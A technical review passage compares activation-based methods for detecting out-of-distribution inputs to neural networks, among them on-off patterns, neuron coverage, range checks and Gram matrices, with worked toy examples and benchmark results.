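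In the toy classifier, the typical cat photograph activates the ear, pupil and snout neurons, which gives the string 111. The distant airplane activates only the ear neuron, which gives 100, and it scores 2 if every stored cat string is 111. The strings therefore keep some information about which neurons are active together. But an unfamiliar input with activations of 2.5, 2.0 and 0.1 also gives 111 and scores 0, although the first two values are far above the training range.

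Olber and colleagues give two reasons to expect that the on-off bits are enough. One is that when a neuron is off for a training image, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, so that image does not change them. They prove this in the supplementary material. The proof shows that the on-off state determines which weights an image can train, but not that the sizes of the positive activations are uninformative.

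The other reason is that networks use far fewer patterns than they could. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that, for networks with random starting weights, the average number of patterns is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. The theoretical maximum, in contrast, grows exponentially with depth. In their experiments, the bound was also tight during training. For images, though, the bound is still enormous. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so for a network with a million neurons the bound is about $2^{61{,}000}$. A familiar image can easily produce a pattern that no training image did, so a detector has to measure the distance between patterns rather than check for an exact match.

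### One linear function per pattern

The on-off pattern of the whole network determines the linear regions that Hein and colleagues used in their theorem about high confidence. For a network with one hidden layer, let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then

$$f(x) = W_2 D (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 D W_1)\,x + (W_2 D b_1 + b_2).$$

As long as the pattern stays the same, $D$ is constant, and so are both expressions in parentheses on the right. Each further layer adds another matrix like $D$.

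For example, let the input be a single number $x$, and let the three hidden neurons compute $\max(0, x)$, $\max(0, x-2)$ and $\max(0, 1-x)$. The logit for "cat" is the sum of the first two, and the logit for "dog" is always 0.

| Input | Pattern | Logit for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| $x \le 0$ | 001 | $0$ |
| $0 < x < 1$ | 101 | $x$ |
| $1 \le x \le 2$ | 100 | $x$ |
| $x > 2$ | 110 | $2x - 2$ |

*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that a network can compute the same linear function under several patterns, as in the middle two rows here. The third neuron switches off at $x = 1$, but the logit does not depend on that neuron. The switch still adds to the Hamming distance between the two patterns.

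The Hamming distance between two patterns can also be a poor guide to how far apart the inputs are. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates regions that are closer to each other in Hamming distance than to a region lying between them. For example, a straight line through the input space might cross three regions where four of the neurons have the states 0000, 1111 and 1000 in turn. Across these four neurons, the two outer regions differ in one position, while the middle region differs from the first in four and from the third in three.

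### Far from the training data

The last region in the table has no upper limit. At $x = 3$ the logit is 4 and the confidence in "cat" is 98.2%. At $x = 10$ the logit is 18 and the confidence is 99.999998%.

Hein and colleagues proved that confidence grows like this when every part of the input is scaled up together. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, show that it is enough for one feature to become extreme, such as a single measurement in a medical record. They also extend the result to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Their argument has four steps:

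- There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. An input moving in a straight line therefore cannot return to a region it has left, and must eventually stay in one.
- Inside that final region, each logit changes linearly with the growing feature. If every logit depends on every feature there, all logits go to plus or minus infinity.
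- The softmax probabilities then approach fixed values. If no two logits change at the same rate, one class approaches 100%.
- Each member of an ensemble has its own final region and its own limiting prediction. Measures computed from the members' predictions, including entropy and mutual information, therefore also approach fixed values.

These values can still be high under the theorem. Two members that become fully confident in different classes have high mutual information, but it no longer reflects how far the input has moved. On a two-dimensional synthetic dataset, Ulmer and Cinà found large areas of constant uncertainty, although mutual information was lowest near the training data. These areas were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ. For one network, the condition on the logits failed at about 6% of the plotted points.

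Changing the classifier can prevent the high confidence, but this doesn't help when the network is frozen. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the training data.

On-off patterns have the same weakness as the softmax. The pattern is constant within a region, so the Hamming score is constant too, and its value depends on which patterns occurred in training. Suppose the training data in the example include $x = 3$, labelled "cat". The stored set then contains the pattern 110, and an input at one million scores 0 because it has the same pattern. If the data end at 1.5 instead, the nearest stored pattern is 100, so inputs at 2.1 and at one million both score 1. The Mahalanobis distance would keep growing as the input increases, because it uses the activation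 values.

Ranking the channels does not avoid the problem. In the final region, each channel's average or maximum eventually becomes a linear function of the scaling factor, so the order of the channels stops changing. Real images cannot be scaled up without limit, but any unfamiliar image that produces a stored pattern also scores 0, however far it is from the training data.

The score can therefore stay the same while epistemic uncertainty grows. Suppose the data are too sparse to rule out either of two models that predict a number and agree at $x = 3$, but have slopes of 2.0 and 1.9 beyond it. Their predictions differ by 100 at $x = 1{,}003$. The uncertainty grows steadily with distance from $x = 3$, but the on-off pattern that determines the score does not change.

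### Results on image classifiers in 2023

Olber and colleagues presented their results in 2023 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They used seven image collections and two pretrained designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Each test involved three collections: one for training, one as unfamiliar validation data for choosing the settings, and one as unfamiliar test data. This avoids tuning a detector on the images used to test it. They averaged the results of 308 such tests for each method.

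The table shows the AUROC for each training set, next to the Mahalanobis distance and the rescaled softmax of Liang and colleagues.

| Trained on | VGG: patterns | VGG: Mahalanobis | VGG: softmax | ResNet: patterns | ResNet: Mahalanobis | ResNet: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.925 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.888 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.834 |
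| CIFAR-10 | 0.836 | 0.887 | 0.915 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.682 | 0.784 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.760 |
| STL10 | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.805 | 0.758 | 0.889 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.929 | 0.843 | 0.749 | 0.833 | 0.818 | 0.832 |
| All tests | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.856 |

On-off patterns had the best average on both networks, but on ResNet their lead over the softmax method was negligible. On CIFAR-10 they did worse than both alternatives. They were much faster than the Mahalanobis distance, taking 8 milliseconds per image on VGG compared with 217.

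The average also depends on good settings. Olber and colleagues tried 16 configurations on each network, varying the number of layers, the way of combining them and the rule for choosing them. They picked configurations for the comparison after running these trials on the benchmark itself, which gives patterns some advantage. On VGG, the configurations' accuracy at separating familiar from unfamiliar images ranged from 79.6% to 83.3%. Only two of the 16 beat the Mahalanobis distance, which reached 82.3%.

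Accuracy varied even more between individual layers, and Olber and colleagues found no layer or setting that worked best on all datasets. In the fifth layer of a VGG network trained on FashionMNIST, raising *p* from 30 to 90 lowered the accuracy on handwritten digits from 83% to 64%, but raised it on random noise from 67% to 79%. Tuning the detector on noise would therefore lead to the wrong setting for digits. On average, settings that did well on the validation data also did well on the test data, but a deployed detector may receive inputs unlike either.

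All these tests measure OOD detection. Olber and colleagues call the distance a measure of uncertainty, but the benchmark does not test whether the distance is larger when the network gives a wrong answer for a familiar image.

### Unknown objects in a scene

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each box. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023) extended the method to object detectors and called it NAPTRON. They compute a pattern for each box from a layer in the part of the network that assigns the labels. In Faster R-CNN, one of the three detectors they tested, fully connected layers process each proposed box separately, so each box has its own pattern. RetinaNet and FCOS use convolutional layers there, so the pattern consists of the on-off states of all channels at the position of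 the box's center.

NAPTRON stores only the patterns of correct boxes from the training images, and scores a new box by the distance from its pattern to the nearest stored pattern for the predicted label. Having only a few detector layers to choose from makes tuning easier. On Faster R-CNN, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.77 depending on the layer. Switching off the weakest neurons, as the image method does, made the results worse, so NAPTRON uses the plain ReLU state.

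In one experiment, the detectors trained on 20 types of object and then processed images containing 80. In the other, they trained on four types of object in driving scenes and then processed images that also contained six more. NAPTRON had the lowest FPR95 in all six combinations of detector and dataset, and the highest AUROC in three. Its FPR95 was still high, between 57% and 87%. For Faster R-CNN in the first experiment, NAPTRON's FPR95 was 57%, against 66% for a method that trains the detector with artificial unfamiliar examples, but that method had the better AUROC (0.82 against 0.78).

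In Olber and colleagues' plot for the bottle class, unknown objects generally scored higher than correctly detected ones. They also report that, across the methods, false detections of background tended to receive higher uncertainty. This suggests some connection between uncertainty and errors, but they did not measure it separately.

NAPTRON can only score boxes that the detector draws, so it cannot flag an unknown object that the detector misses. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) introduced a benchmark that also counts missed objects and groups unknown objects by how much they resemble the known ones.

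### Binary patterns since 2025

Recent work has mostly used on-off patterns as one part of a larger method. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) estimates the most probable patterns for each class from the average and covariance of its images. These estimates could replace a large store of patterns. The test used a network with 48 hidden neurons and measured how many patterns from MNIST test digits fell within the estimated sets. It did not measure how well the method detects unfamiliar inputs.

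Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative recent test in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. For fully connected networks, they group similar training inputs by the Hamming distance between their on-off patterns, then record the range of activation values within each group. For convolutional networks, they replace the single bit per channel with the share of positions where the channel is on, so a channel that is on at 12 of 16 positions gets 0.75. This share depends only on the on-off states and changes little when an object moves across the image.

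In one experiment they scored images by these shares alone, counting how many fell outside the ranges recorded in training. They compared this with the same score computed from each channel's minimum or maximum value in the same layers. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positions on | 0.958 | 0.902 | 0.872 | 0.721 |
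| Minimum value | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| Maximum value | 0.933 | 0.897 | 0.875 | 0.758 |

The on-off states were enough to detect very unfamiliar images, and on CIFAR-10 they did better than the values. They were clearly worse than either alternative for near-OOD images on CIFAR-100, possibly because similar objects activate the same channels in much the same places and differ mainly in how strongly they do so. The choice of signal for grouping the training images had little effect. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not include the Hamming detector in their main comparison with other methods, so these results don't show how it ranks against newer detectors.

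Binary patterns also fit many current networks less well. As Ulmer and Cinà note, language models often use GELU, a smooth approximation of ReLU. A GELU neuron has no range of inputs over which its output is exactly zero, so it has no natural "off" state. When Yahiaoui and colleagues applied their method to vision transformers, they grouped and scored the images by the values from the last block of layers instead of by on-off states.

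## The range of values each neuron takes

The ear neuron of the toy classifier is on for both a typical cat (0.8) and the airplane (2.5), so its on-off state cannot separate them. A density estimate could, but it needs a model of the whole layer. It requires less computation to record which values each neuron takes on the training data, then check a new input against them one neuron at a time.

### Neuron activation coverage

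Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, took the idea of coverage from software testing, where it measures how much of a program the tests have run. Code that no test has reached may contain hidden bugs. Similarly, a network may make mistakes when its neurons are in states that the training data rarely produced.

A neuron's state combines its activation with its effect on the prediction. Let $p$ be the softmax probabilities for $C$ classes and let $u$ give every class the same probability, $1/C$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

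$$D(u\,\|\,p) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c \log\frac{u_c}{p_c}.$$

It is zero when the prediction is uniform and grows as the network rules out classes. For a layer with activations $z$, the states are

$$\hat z = \sigma\!\left(z \odot \frac{\partial D}{\partial z}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha t}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and $\alpha$ controls how steep the function $\sigma$ is. The derivative of $D$ with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - 1/C$. If a neuron barely affects the logits, or if the prediction is almost uniform, the product is close to zero and the state is close to 0.5.

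The next step is to run training images through the network and make a histogram of each neuron's states. This gives a density $\kappa_i$ for neuron $i$. The coverage of a state, and the score of an input $x$ over the $N$ neurons of a layer, are

$$\Phi_i(\hat z_i) = \frac{\min\bigl(\kappa_i(\hat z_i),\, r\bigr)}{r}, \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi_i(\hat z_i).$$

The constant $r$ is the density at which a state counts as fully covered. Liu and colleagues add up the scores of several layers, and a low total marks the input as unfamiliar.

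The ear neuron example uses $\alpha = 1$, $r = 1$ and histogram bins of width 0.1. The "cat" logit changes three times as fast as the neuron's activation, so the derivative is 3 × (confidence in "cat" − 0.5).

| Photograph | Activation | Confidence in "cat" | Product | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.8 | 98.0% | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| Airplane | 2.5 | 99.9% | 3.74 | 0.98 |

If 20% of the training photographs have a state between 0.7 and 0.8, the density there is 0.2/0.1, or 2. This is above $r$, so the cat's coverage is 1. If only 5% were in that bin, the density and the coverage would both be 0.5. No training activation exceeded 1, so no training photograph had a product above 1.5 or a state above 0.82. The airplane's bin is therefore empty, and its coverage is 0.

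In one layer of an ImageNet network, multiplying the activation by the derivative lowered the FPR95 from 35.7% to 16.6%. Because the derivative depends on the softmax probabilities, coverage partly measures the network's confidence as well as its hidden activations.

### Image results from 2023

Liu and colleagues compared coverage with 21 other detectors on pretrained networks. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four unfamiliar collections for CIFAR and three for ImageNet. ViM combines the logits with the hidden features, and ASH removes small activations and rescales the rest.

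| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.946 | 0.870 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.908 |
| ViM | 0.935 | 0.817 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.897 | 0.694 | 0.742 | 0.926 |
| ASH | 0.785 | 0.806 | 0.957 | 0.516 |

Coverage's main strength was its consistency. ASH was slightly better than coverage on ResNet-50 but close to chance on the transformer. When the two ImageNet networks were each tested on three unfamiliar collections, coverage had the best score in only one of the six pairings, but it had the best average over the two networks on every collection. It did clearly worse than a variant of the Mahalanobis distance when the CIFAR-100 network was tested on photographs of places, with an AUROC of 0.731 compared with 0.834.

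The histograms needed little data, only 1,000 training images for the ResNets. The choice of layers mattered more. On CIFAR-100, the last block of layers alone gave an AUROC of 0.584, and adding the block before it raised this to 0.853. Raising the steepness $\alpha$ from 100 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10 lowered the AUROC from 0.932 to 0.547, probably because almost every state was then close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues chose such settings using a validation set.

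### Coverage for networks that predict a number

A regression network has no class probabilities to compare with a uniform prediction. Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that the uniform prediction is also the average output when all classes are equally common. They therefore replace the divergence with the Mahalanobis distance between the network's output and its average output on familiar data. They also use $1/S$ as the uncertainty, so that high values mean the input is unfamiliar, and keep the rest of the method the same.

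The replacement loses information about the network's confidence. In a classifier, the derivative shrinks when confidence is low. With a single output $\hat y$, the distance is $|\hat y - \bar y|/s$, where $\bar y$ is the average output and $s$ a standard deviation. Its derivative with respect to $\hat y$ is $1/s$ above the average and $-1/s$ below it, so its size is always the same. The state therefore reflects only how much the neuron contributes to the output.

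Franke and colleagues trained a small network on each of ten datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly tabular data. They created unfamiliar inputs by shifting every feature by about four standard deviations, then measured how well each uncertainty score correlated with whether an input was shifted. Coverage had the highest correlation on six datasets, ahead of a ten-member ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. But this was an easy test, since a shift that large is often visible in the raw features. They also tuned coverage's settings on unfamiliar data generated for the purpose, which gave it an advantage.

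Franke and colleagues measured how well each score correlated with the network's squared error on ordinary test data. Coverage had the lowest correlation of the three methods on seven of the ten datasets. They see this as a sign that coverage responds specifically to unfamiliar inputs. Some of the error may come from noise in the data, which a measure of epistemic uncertainty should ignore. Even so, a user who wants to know which predictions to distrust would usually learn more from the ensemble or from dropout. Postels, Segu and colleagues found a similar gap between how well feature densities detect novelty and how well they detect errors.

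### Counting values outside a range

Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, use a simpler check that needs no derivative. They run clean data through a trained network and store two numbers per neuron, a low and a high quantile of its values. With $Q_i(q)$ as the value below which a fraction $q$ of neuron $i$'s values fall, the normal range and the score are

$$I_i = \bigl[\,Q_i(q),\; Q_i(1-q)\,\bigr], \qquad s(x) = \text{number of neurons with } z_i(x) \notin I_i.$$

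A familiar input also produces some out-of-range values. With $q = 1\%$, each neuron is out of range for 2% of the clean data, so a familiar input to a network with 2,000 monitored neurons has about 40 values out of range on average. One threshold that Hinkamp and colleagues used was 10% of the neurons, or 200 here.

On 12 tabular datasets, RangeAD achieved an average AUROC of at least 0.79 with each of three classifier sizes, while the best of 18 separate anomaly detectors reached 0.76. The network already computes the activations, so RangeAD's check added only about 2 milliseconds. The best competing detector took roughly 100 times as long.

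On recordings of city sounds, with gunshots as the unfamiliar class, RangeAD reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.80 for the best of three competitors. For images, Hinkamp and colleagues used a transformer trained on ImageNet, with astronomy pictures and optical illusions as unfamiliar data. RangeAD reached an AUROC of 0.97 on the two collections together, compared with 0.66 for the best competitor. The image test was fairly easy, because the familiar images came from ten easily recognised ImageNet classes and included training images. It also left out detectors designed for image classifiers, such as coverage, so it doesn't show how RangeAD compares with them.

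One experiment measured RangeAD's AUROC on the tabular data after each round of training. Before training, its average was already higher than almost all its competitors'. An untrained network computes random combinations of the input features, and unusual inputs often push some of these combinations out of their usual range. Training improved the AUROC further, but an untrained network has learned nothing about its task. A large part of the signal therefore measures how unusual the input is and gives little information about what the model has failed to learn.

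### What a check of single neurons misses

RangeAD counts no violations for the distant airplane, because its activations of 1.0, 0 and 0 are all within their training ranges. Coverage can also miss the airplane. The network's confidence in "cat" is 95%, which gives the ear neuron a state of 0.79, in the same well-covered bin as the typical cat. The pupil neuron has a state of 0.5, as it does for every dog photograph in which it detects no slit pupils. The snout neuron also has a state of 0.5, which is common if the neuron is inactive for many flat-faced cats. Only the combination of an active ear neuron and an inactive pupil neuron is unusual, and neither method records combinations.

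On-off patterns preserve some of these combinations, and correlations between channels measure them directly. Coverage links neurons only indirectly, through the derivative in each state, which depends on the prediction and therefore on the whole layer.

Another problem is that averaging dilutes the effect of a single abnormal value. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, one value never seen in training lowers the average coverage by at most 0.001. If we multiplied the neurons' densities instead, one impossible value would be enough to reject the input. RangeAD has the same weakness, and it also ignores how far a value falls outside the range, so an activation of 2.5 and one of a million each add 1 to the count.

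In return, these methods need very little storage. For 512 features, RangeAD stores 1,024 numbers, less than 1% of the number in a full covariance matrix.

### Which way activations move

A range check works best if unfamiliar inputs push activations to extremes. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) found such extremes in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average activation was nearly the same for every neuron on familiar images, but on unfamiliar images it varied much more between neurons, and some had sharp peaks. The difference was smaller in earlier layers.

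Their remedy is to cap every activation at a limit $c$ before computing the logits:

$$\bar z_i = \min(z_i, c).$$

They set the cap at the 90th percentile of familiar activations, then computed an energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Higher scores indicate more familiar inputs. In the toy classifier, the typical cat scores 4.5 and the first airplane 7.5, so the airplane appears more familiar. Capping activations at 1 leaves the cat's score unchanged but lowers the airplane's to 3.1. On four unfamiliar image collections, capping lowered the average FPR95 from 58% to 31%.

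Sun and colleagues trace the peaks partly to batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values by a mean and variance computed from the training data. When they used the mean and variance of the unfamiliar images instead, the peaks disappeared. A deployed detector could not use this fix, because that requires knowing in advance which images are unfamiliar. Networks with two other kinds of normalization also had irregular activations on unfamiliar images, so batch normalization cannot be the only cause.

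Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result in *DAVIS*. They computed each channel's mean, maximum and standard deviation before the network averages the channel over image positions. In most channels, all three were higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

The two observations are compatible. Suppose ten channels each have an average activation of 0.5 on familiar images, and on unfamiliar images eight of them drop to 0.3 and two rise to 1.4. Familiar images then have the higher average in most channels, as Hassan and colleagues found, while the unfamiliar averages vary more and have a few high peaks, as Sun and colleagues found. The measures of spread also differ, since Sun and colleagues compared neurons with each other, whereas the standard deviation in *DAVIS* is taken across positions within one channel.

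The mathematical model that Sun and colleagues use to explain why capping works is harder to reconcile with the findings of Hassan and colleagues. The model centers familiar and unfamiliar activations on the same value and skews only the unfamiliar ones upwards. Most channels would then be higher on unfamiliar images, which those findings do not show.

A range check detects unusually high activations more easily than unusually low ones. A channel that responds to fur activates weakly on many familiar images, so a low value is seldom out of range. After ReLU, the lower limit of the range is often zero, and no activation can fall below it.

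Hassan and colleagues use the drops in another way, by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to each channel's average, or replacing the average with the maximum, before passing the result to an existing detector. These statistics can distinguish channels that have the same average. A channel with values of 0, 0, 0 and 2 at four positions has the same average as one with 0.5 everywhere, but its maximum is 2 instead of 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87 instead of 0. With the standard deviation and a nearest-neighbor detector, the average FPR95 on Swin-B, a vision transformer, fell from 69% to 37% across five far-OOD collections. On ResNet-50, the best existing method improved only from 25% to 23%. Near-OOD images remained difficult, with an FPR95 of 59% on Swin-B and 76% on ResNet-50.

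In their experiments, the benefit of capping also depended on the network. Capping lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 59% to 35% on ResNet-50 and from 78% to 59% on Swin-B, but on ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, it rose from 50% to 52%. Hassan and colleagues suggest that the different normalization and activation functions in newer networks are responsible.

### Concepts without a stable pattern

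All these comparisons average over many unfamiliar images. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (September 2026) asked whether images of a single unfamiliar concept produce similar activations in the network. They chose microscopy images and Rangoli, a South Asian art form with geometric and floral patterns. Neither is an ImageNet class. They compared these with cats, dogs and cars, using 100 images of each concept.

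For each concept, they averaged the activations in the last hidden layer and divided them by their sum, which gives the share $Q_k$ of each neuron $k$. They converted each image to shares $P_k$ in the same way and computed the divergence

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}.$$

If two neurons average 80% and 20% of the total activation, an image with the same shares has a divergence of 0, and an image with the shares reversed has a divergence of 0.83. Multiplying all activations by ten doesn't change the divergence, because it depends only on the shares and not on the overall strength of the activations.

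Rangoli and microscopy images differed from their own average pattern much more than images of cats, dogs and cars did, in both ResNet-50 and a smaller network, MobileNetV2. Their predicted labels were also scattered. ResNet-50's most common label covered 22% of the Rangoli images and 15% of the microscopy images. Depending on the concept and network, the five most common labels covered 37–63% of the images for the unfamiliar concepts and 89–99% for the familiar ones. Part of this contrast arises because Ponde and colleagues merged the labels of individual breeds and car types into broader groups when counting.

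The measure did not detect every change. Turkish street scenes differed from the average pattern for Indian street scenes more than other Indian scenes did, but standing cats matched the average pattern for sleeping cats about as well as other sleeping cats did.

Ponde and colleagues call their findings indicative rather than conclusive. One alternative explanation is that the Rangoli and microscopy images were more varied than the photographs of cats, dogs and cars. Repeating the test on a familiar class with equally varied images would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of variety.

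## Correlations between channels within a layer

A range check on single neurons accepts the distant airplane, but a range check on products of activations would flag it, because the product of its ear and pupil activations is 0, unlike a cat's. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) builds a detector for convolutional networks on this idea. The detector compares the products of channels in a new image with the range of those products in training images with the same predicted label. Products outside that range raise the score, so a high score indicates a mismatch between the predicted label and the hidden activity behind it.

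### From products to a score

Let $F_l$ hold the activations of layer $l$, with one row per channel and one column per image position. The Gram matrix is $F_l F_l^\top$. Its entry for two channels is the product of their activations at each position, summed over all positions. The diagonal entries multiply each channel by itself. Sastry and Oore extend this to a matrix of order $p$,

$$G_l^p = \bigl(F_l^p\,(F_l^p)^\top\bigr)^{1/p},$$

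where the power and the root apply to each number separately. Order 1 is the ordinary Gram matrix. The detector works on a frozen network in five steps:

1. Compute the matrices of orders 1 to 10 for every layer and every training image. The matrices are symmetric, so half of each is enough.
2. For each class, record the minimum and maximum of every entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class.
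3. For a new image, look up the bounds for its predicted class and compute how far each entry $v$ lies outside them:

$$\delta(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min \le v \le \max,\\ (\min - v)/|\min| & \text{if } v < \min,\\ (v - \max)/|\max| & \text{if } v > \max. \end{cases}$$

4. Add up the deviations in each layer to get $\delta_l$, divide by the average $\delta_l$ of held-out familiar images, and sum over the layers: $\Delta = \sum_l \delta_l / \mathbb{E}[\delta_l]$.
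5. Flag the image if $\Delta$ is above a threshold that 95% of familiar test images stay below.

Suppose that, for one image, channel a has the activations (1, 2, 0) at three positions and channel b has (0, 1, 3). Their entry in the Gram matrix is 1×0 + 2×1 + 0×3 = 2. For a second image with the same activations in a but (1, 3, 0) in b, the entry is 1×1 + 2×3 + 0×0 = 7. With training bounds of 4 and 9, only the first image is flagged, with a deviation of (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5.

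Channel b has the same three values in both images, so its average, maximum and range can't distinguish them. A Mahalanobis distance computed from channel averages can't either, because its covariance matrix describes how the averages vary between images, not where in an image two channels are active together.

The division in step 4 stops layers with many channels from dominating the total. If an image deviates by 6 in a layer where familiar images average 3, and by 0.5 in a layer where they average 0.1, the two layers contribute 2 and 5 to the total.

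Storing bounds for every pair of channels in a single 512-channel layer takes about 26 million numbers for ten orders and ten classes. To save memory, Sastry and Oore replaced each row of the matrix with its sum, which leaves one number per channel, order and class. They found that this changed the results by less than 0.5%, and used it for all their published figures. However, a row sum can hide a change in one pair's product if another product in the same row changes by an equal and opposite amount.

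### Texture and higher orders

Gram matrices became popular in image processing through style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. They describe textures well because the sum over positions discards the layout. If we rearrange the activations of both channels in the same way, so that a is (2, 0, 1) and b is (1, 3, 0), the entry is still 2. *Gram-MMD* (2026), which uses these matrices to judge how realistic images look, describes them as recording which textural patterns occur together, wherever they appear.

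The entries also depend on how strong the activations are. Doubling the activations of channel a doubles its entry with channel b, even though where the two channels overlap hasn't changed. An entry outside its bounds can therefore mean that the two channels overlap in an unusual way, or that one of them is unusually strong or weak.

Higher orders give more weight to the strongest activations. For the second arrangement in the example, the entry is 7 at order 1, $\sqrt{1^2 + 6^2} \approx 6.1$ at order 2 and 6.0 at order 10, where it nearly equals the largest single product, 6. Sastry and Oore introduced these orders after noticing that some unfamiliar images escaped detection because many tiny activations added up to an ordinary value. A product of 0.04 at each of 100 positions gives 4 at order 1, the same as a single product of 4. At order 10, the 100 small products give only 0.06, while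 the single product still gives 4.

### The original experiments

Sastry and Oore tested a pretrained ResNet and a pretrained DenseNet (in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers). They used versions of each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). The unfamiliar images came from the other datasets, TinyImageNet, and two collections of scenes, LSUN and iSUN. The table shows the FPR95 for some of the ResNet tests.

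| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Rescaled softmax | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 49.5% | 29.7% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 59.0% | 32.1% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.7% | 37.3% | 8.1% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 79.6% | 63.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 20.2% | 1.6% | 14.2% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 21.0% | 18.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

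In the reported results, the Gram detector was best in 15 of 24 tests of detecting unfamiliar images, tied for best in six and second in three. It had used no unfamiliar images before the tests, whereas the rescaled softmax and the Mahalanobis detector were tuned on samples from the same dataset they then had to detect.

Shallow layers were much more informative than deep ones, especially for the networks trained on CIFAR-100. Higher orders improved detection in 24 of 28 cases, with little change beyond order 4.

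Some of this success may come from how the test images were prepared. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 on LSUN was 0.4% on scenes shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, but 10.2% on crops of that size. Shrinking a large photograph alters its fine texture, which shallow layers respond to strongly. But crops also show less of each scene, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resizing.

### How much the correlations contribute

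Sastry and Oore also tested the detector without the correlations. A diagonal entry involves only one channel, so a detector that uses only the diagonal contains no information about pairs. They also replaced the minimum and maximum with a mean and variance, and left out the division in step 4. These are the average FPR95 values, excluding the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pairs:

| Version | Diagonal only | Off-diagonal only | Full matrix |
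|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum, normalized | 4.6% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Minimum and maximum, not normalized | 12.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Mean and variance, normalized | 13.4% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| Mean and variance, not normalized | 22.7% | 16.3% | 16.7% |

Adding the correlations lowered the FPR95 by only 0.3 percentage points in the best version, but helped more in the weaker versions. In one that used a mean and variance, for example, the CIFAR-100 ResNet accepted 32% of TinyImageNet images using the diagonal entries and 16% using the off-diagonal entries.

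Channel b's diagonal entry is 10 in both arrangements, so the diagonal cannot distinguish them. The diagonal version's good results suggest that far-OOD images seldom differ from familiar ones in arrangement alone. At high orders, a diagonal entry is close to the square of the channel's largest activation, so the diagonal version does little more than check whether each channel's peak falls within a range set separately for each class.

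Those separate ranges can account for some of the detections that we might credit to correlations. In the toy example, the pupil neuron is often inactive across the full set of training photographs, because dogs have round pupils, but it may never be inactive in the photographs labelled "cat". A range for cats alone would then flag the distant airplane without multiplying any activations together.

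### Why near-OOD images escape

The Gram detector does poorly when the unfamiliar images resemble the training data. It had an AUROC of 0.79 and an FPR95 of 67% on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. With the two datasets swapped, the AUROC was 0.68 and the FPR95 was 88%, not far from the 95% that random scores would give.

Texture statistics are poorly suited to detecting this kind of change. The trucks in CIFAR-10 and the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 both show painted metal, glass and rubber against similar backgrounds, and differ mainly in the shape and arrangement of their parts. The Gram matrix discards most of that arrangement when it sums over positions. The only shape information left is what the deep channels have already encoded, and the deep layers contribute least to this detector's success.

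The bounds are also coarse. One odd training image can widen a range, and a small shift in many entries adds nothing to the score because each entry stays within its range. Sastry and Oore acknowledge that the minimum and maximum are too crude for fine distinctions.

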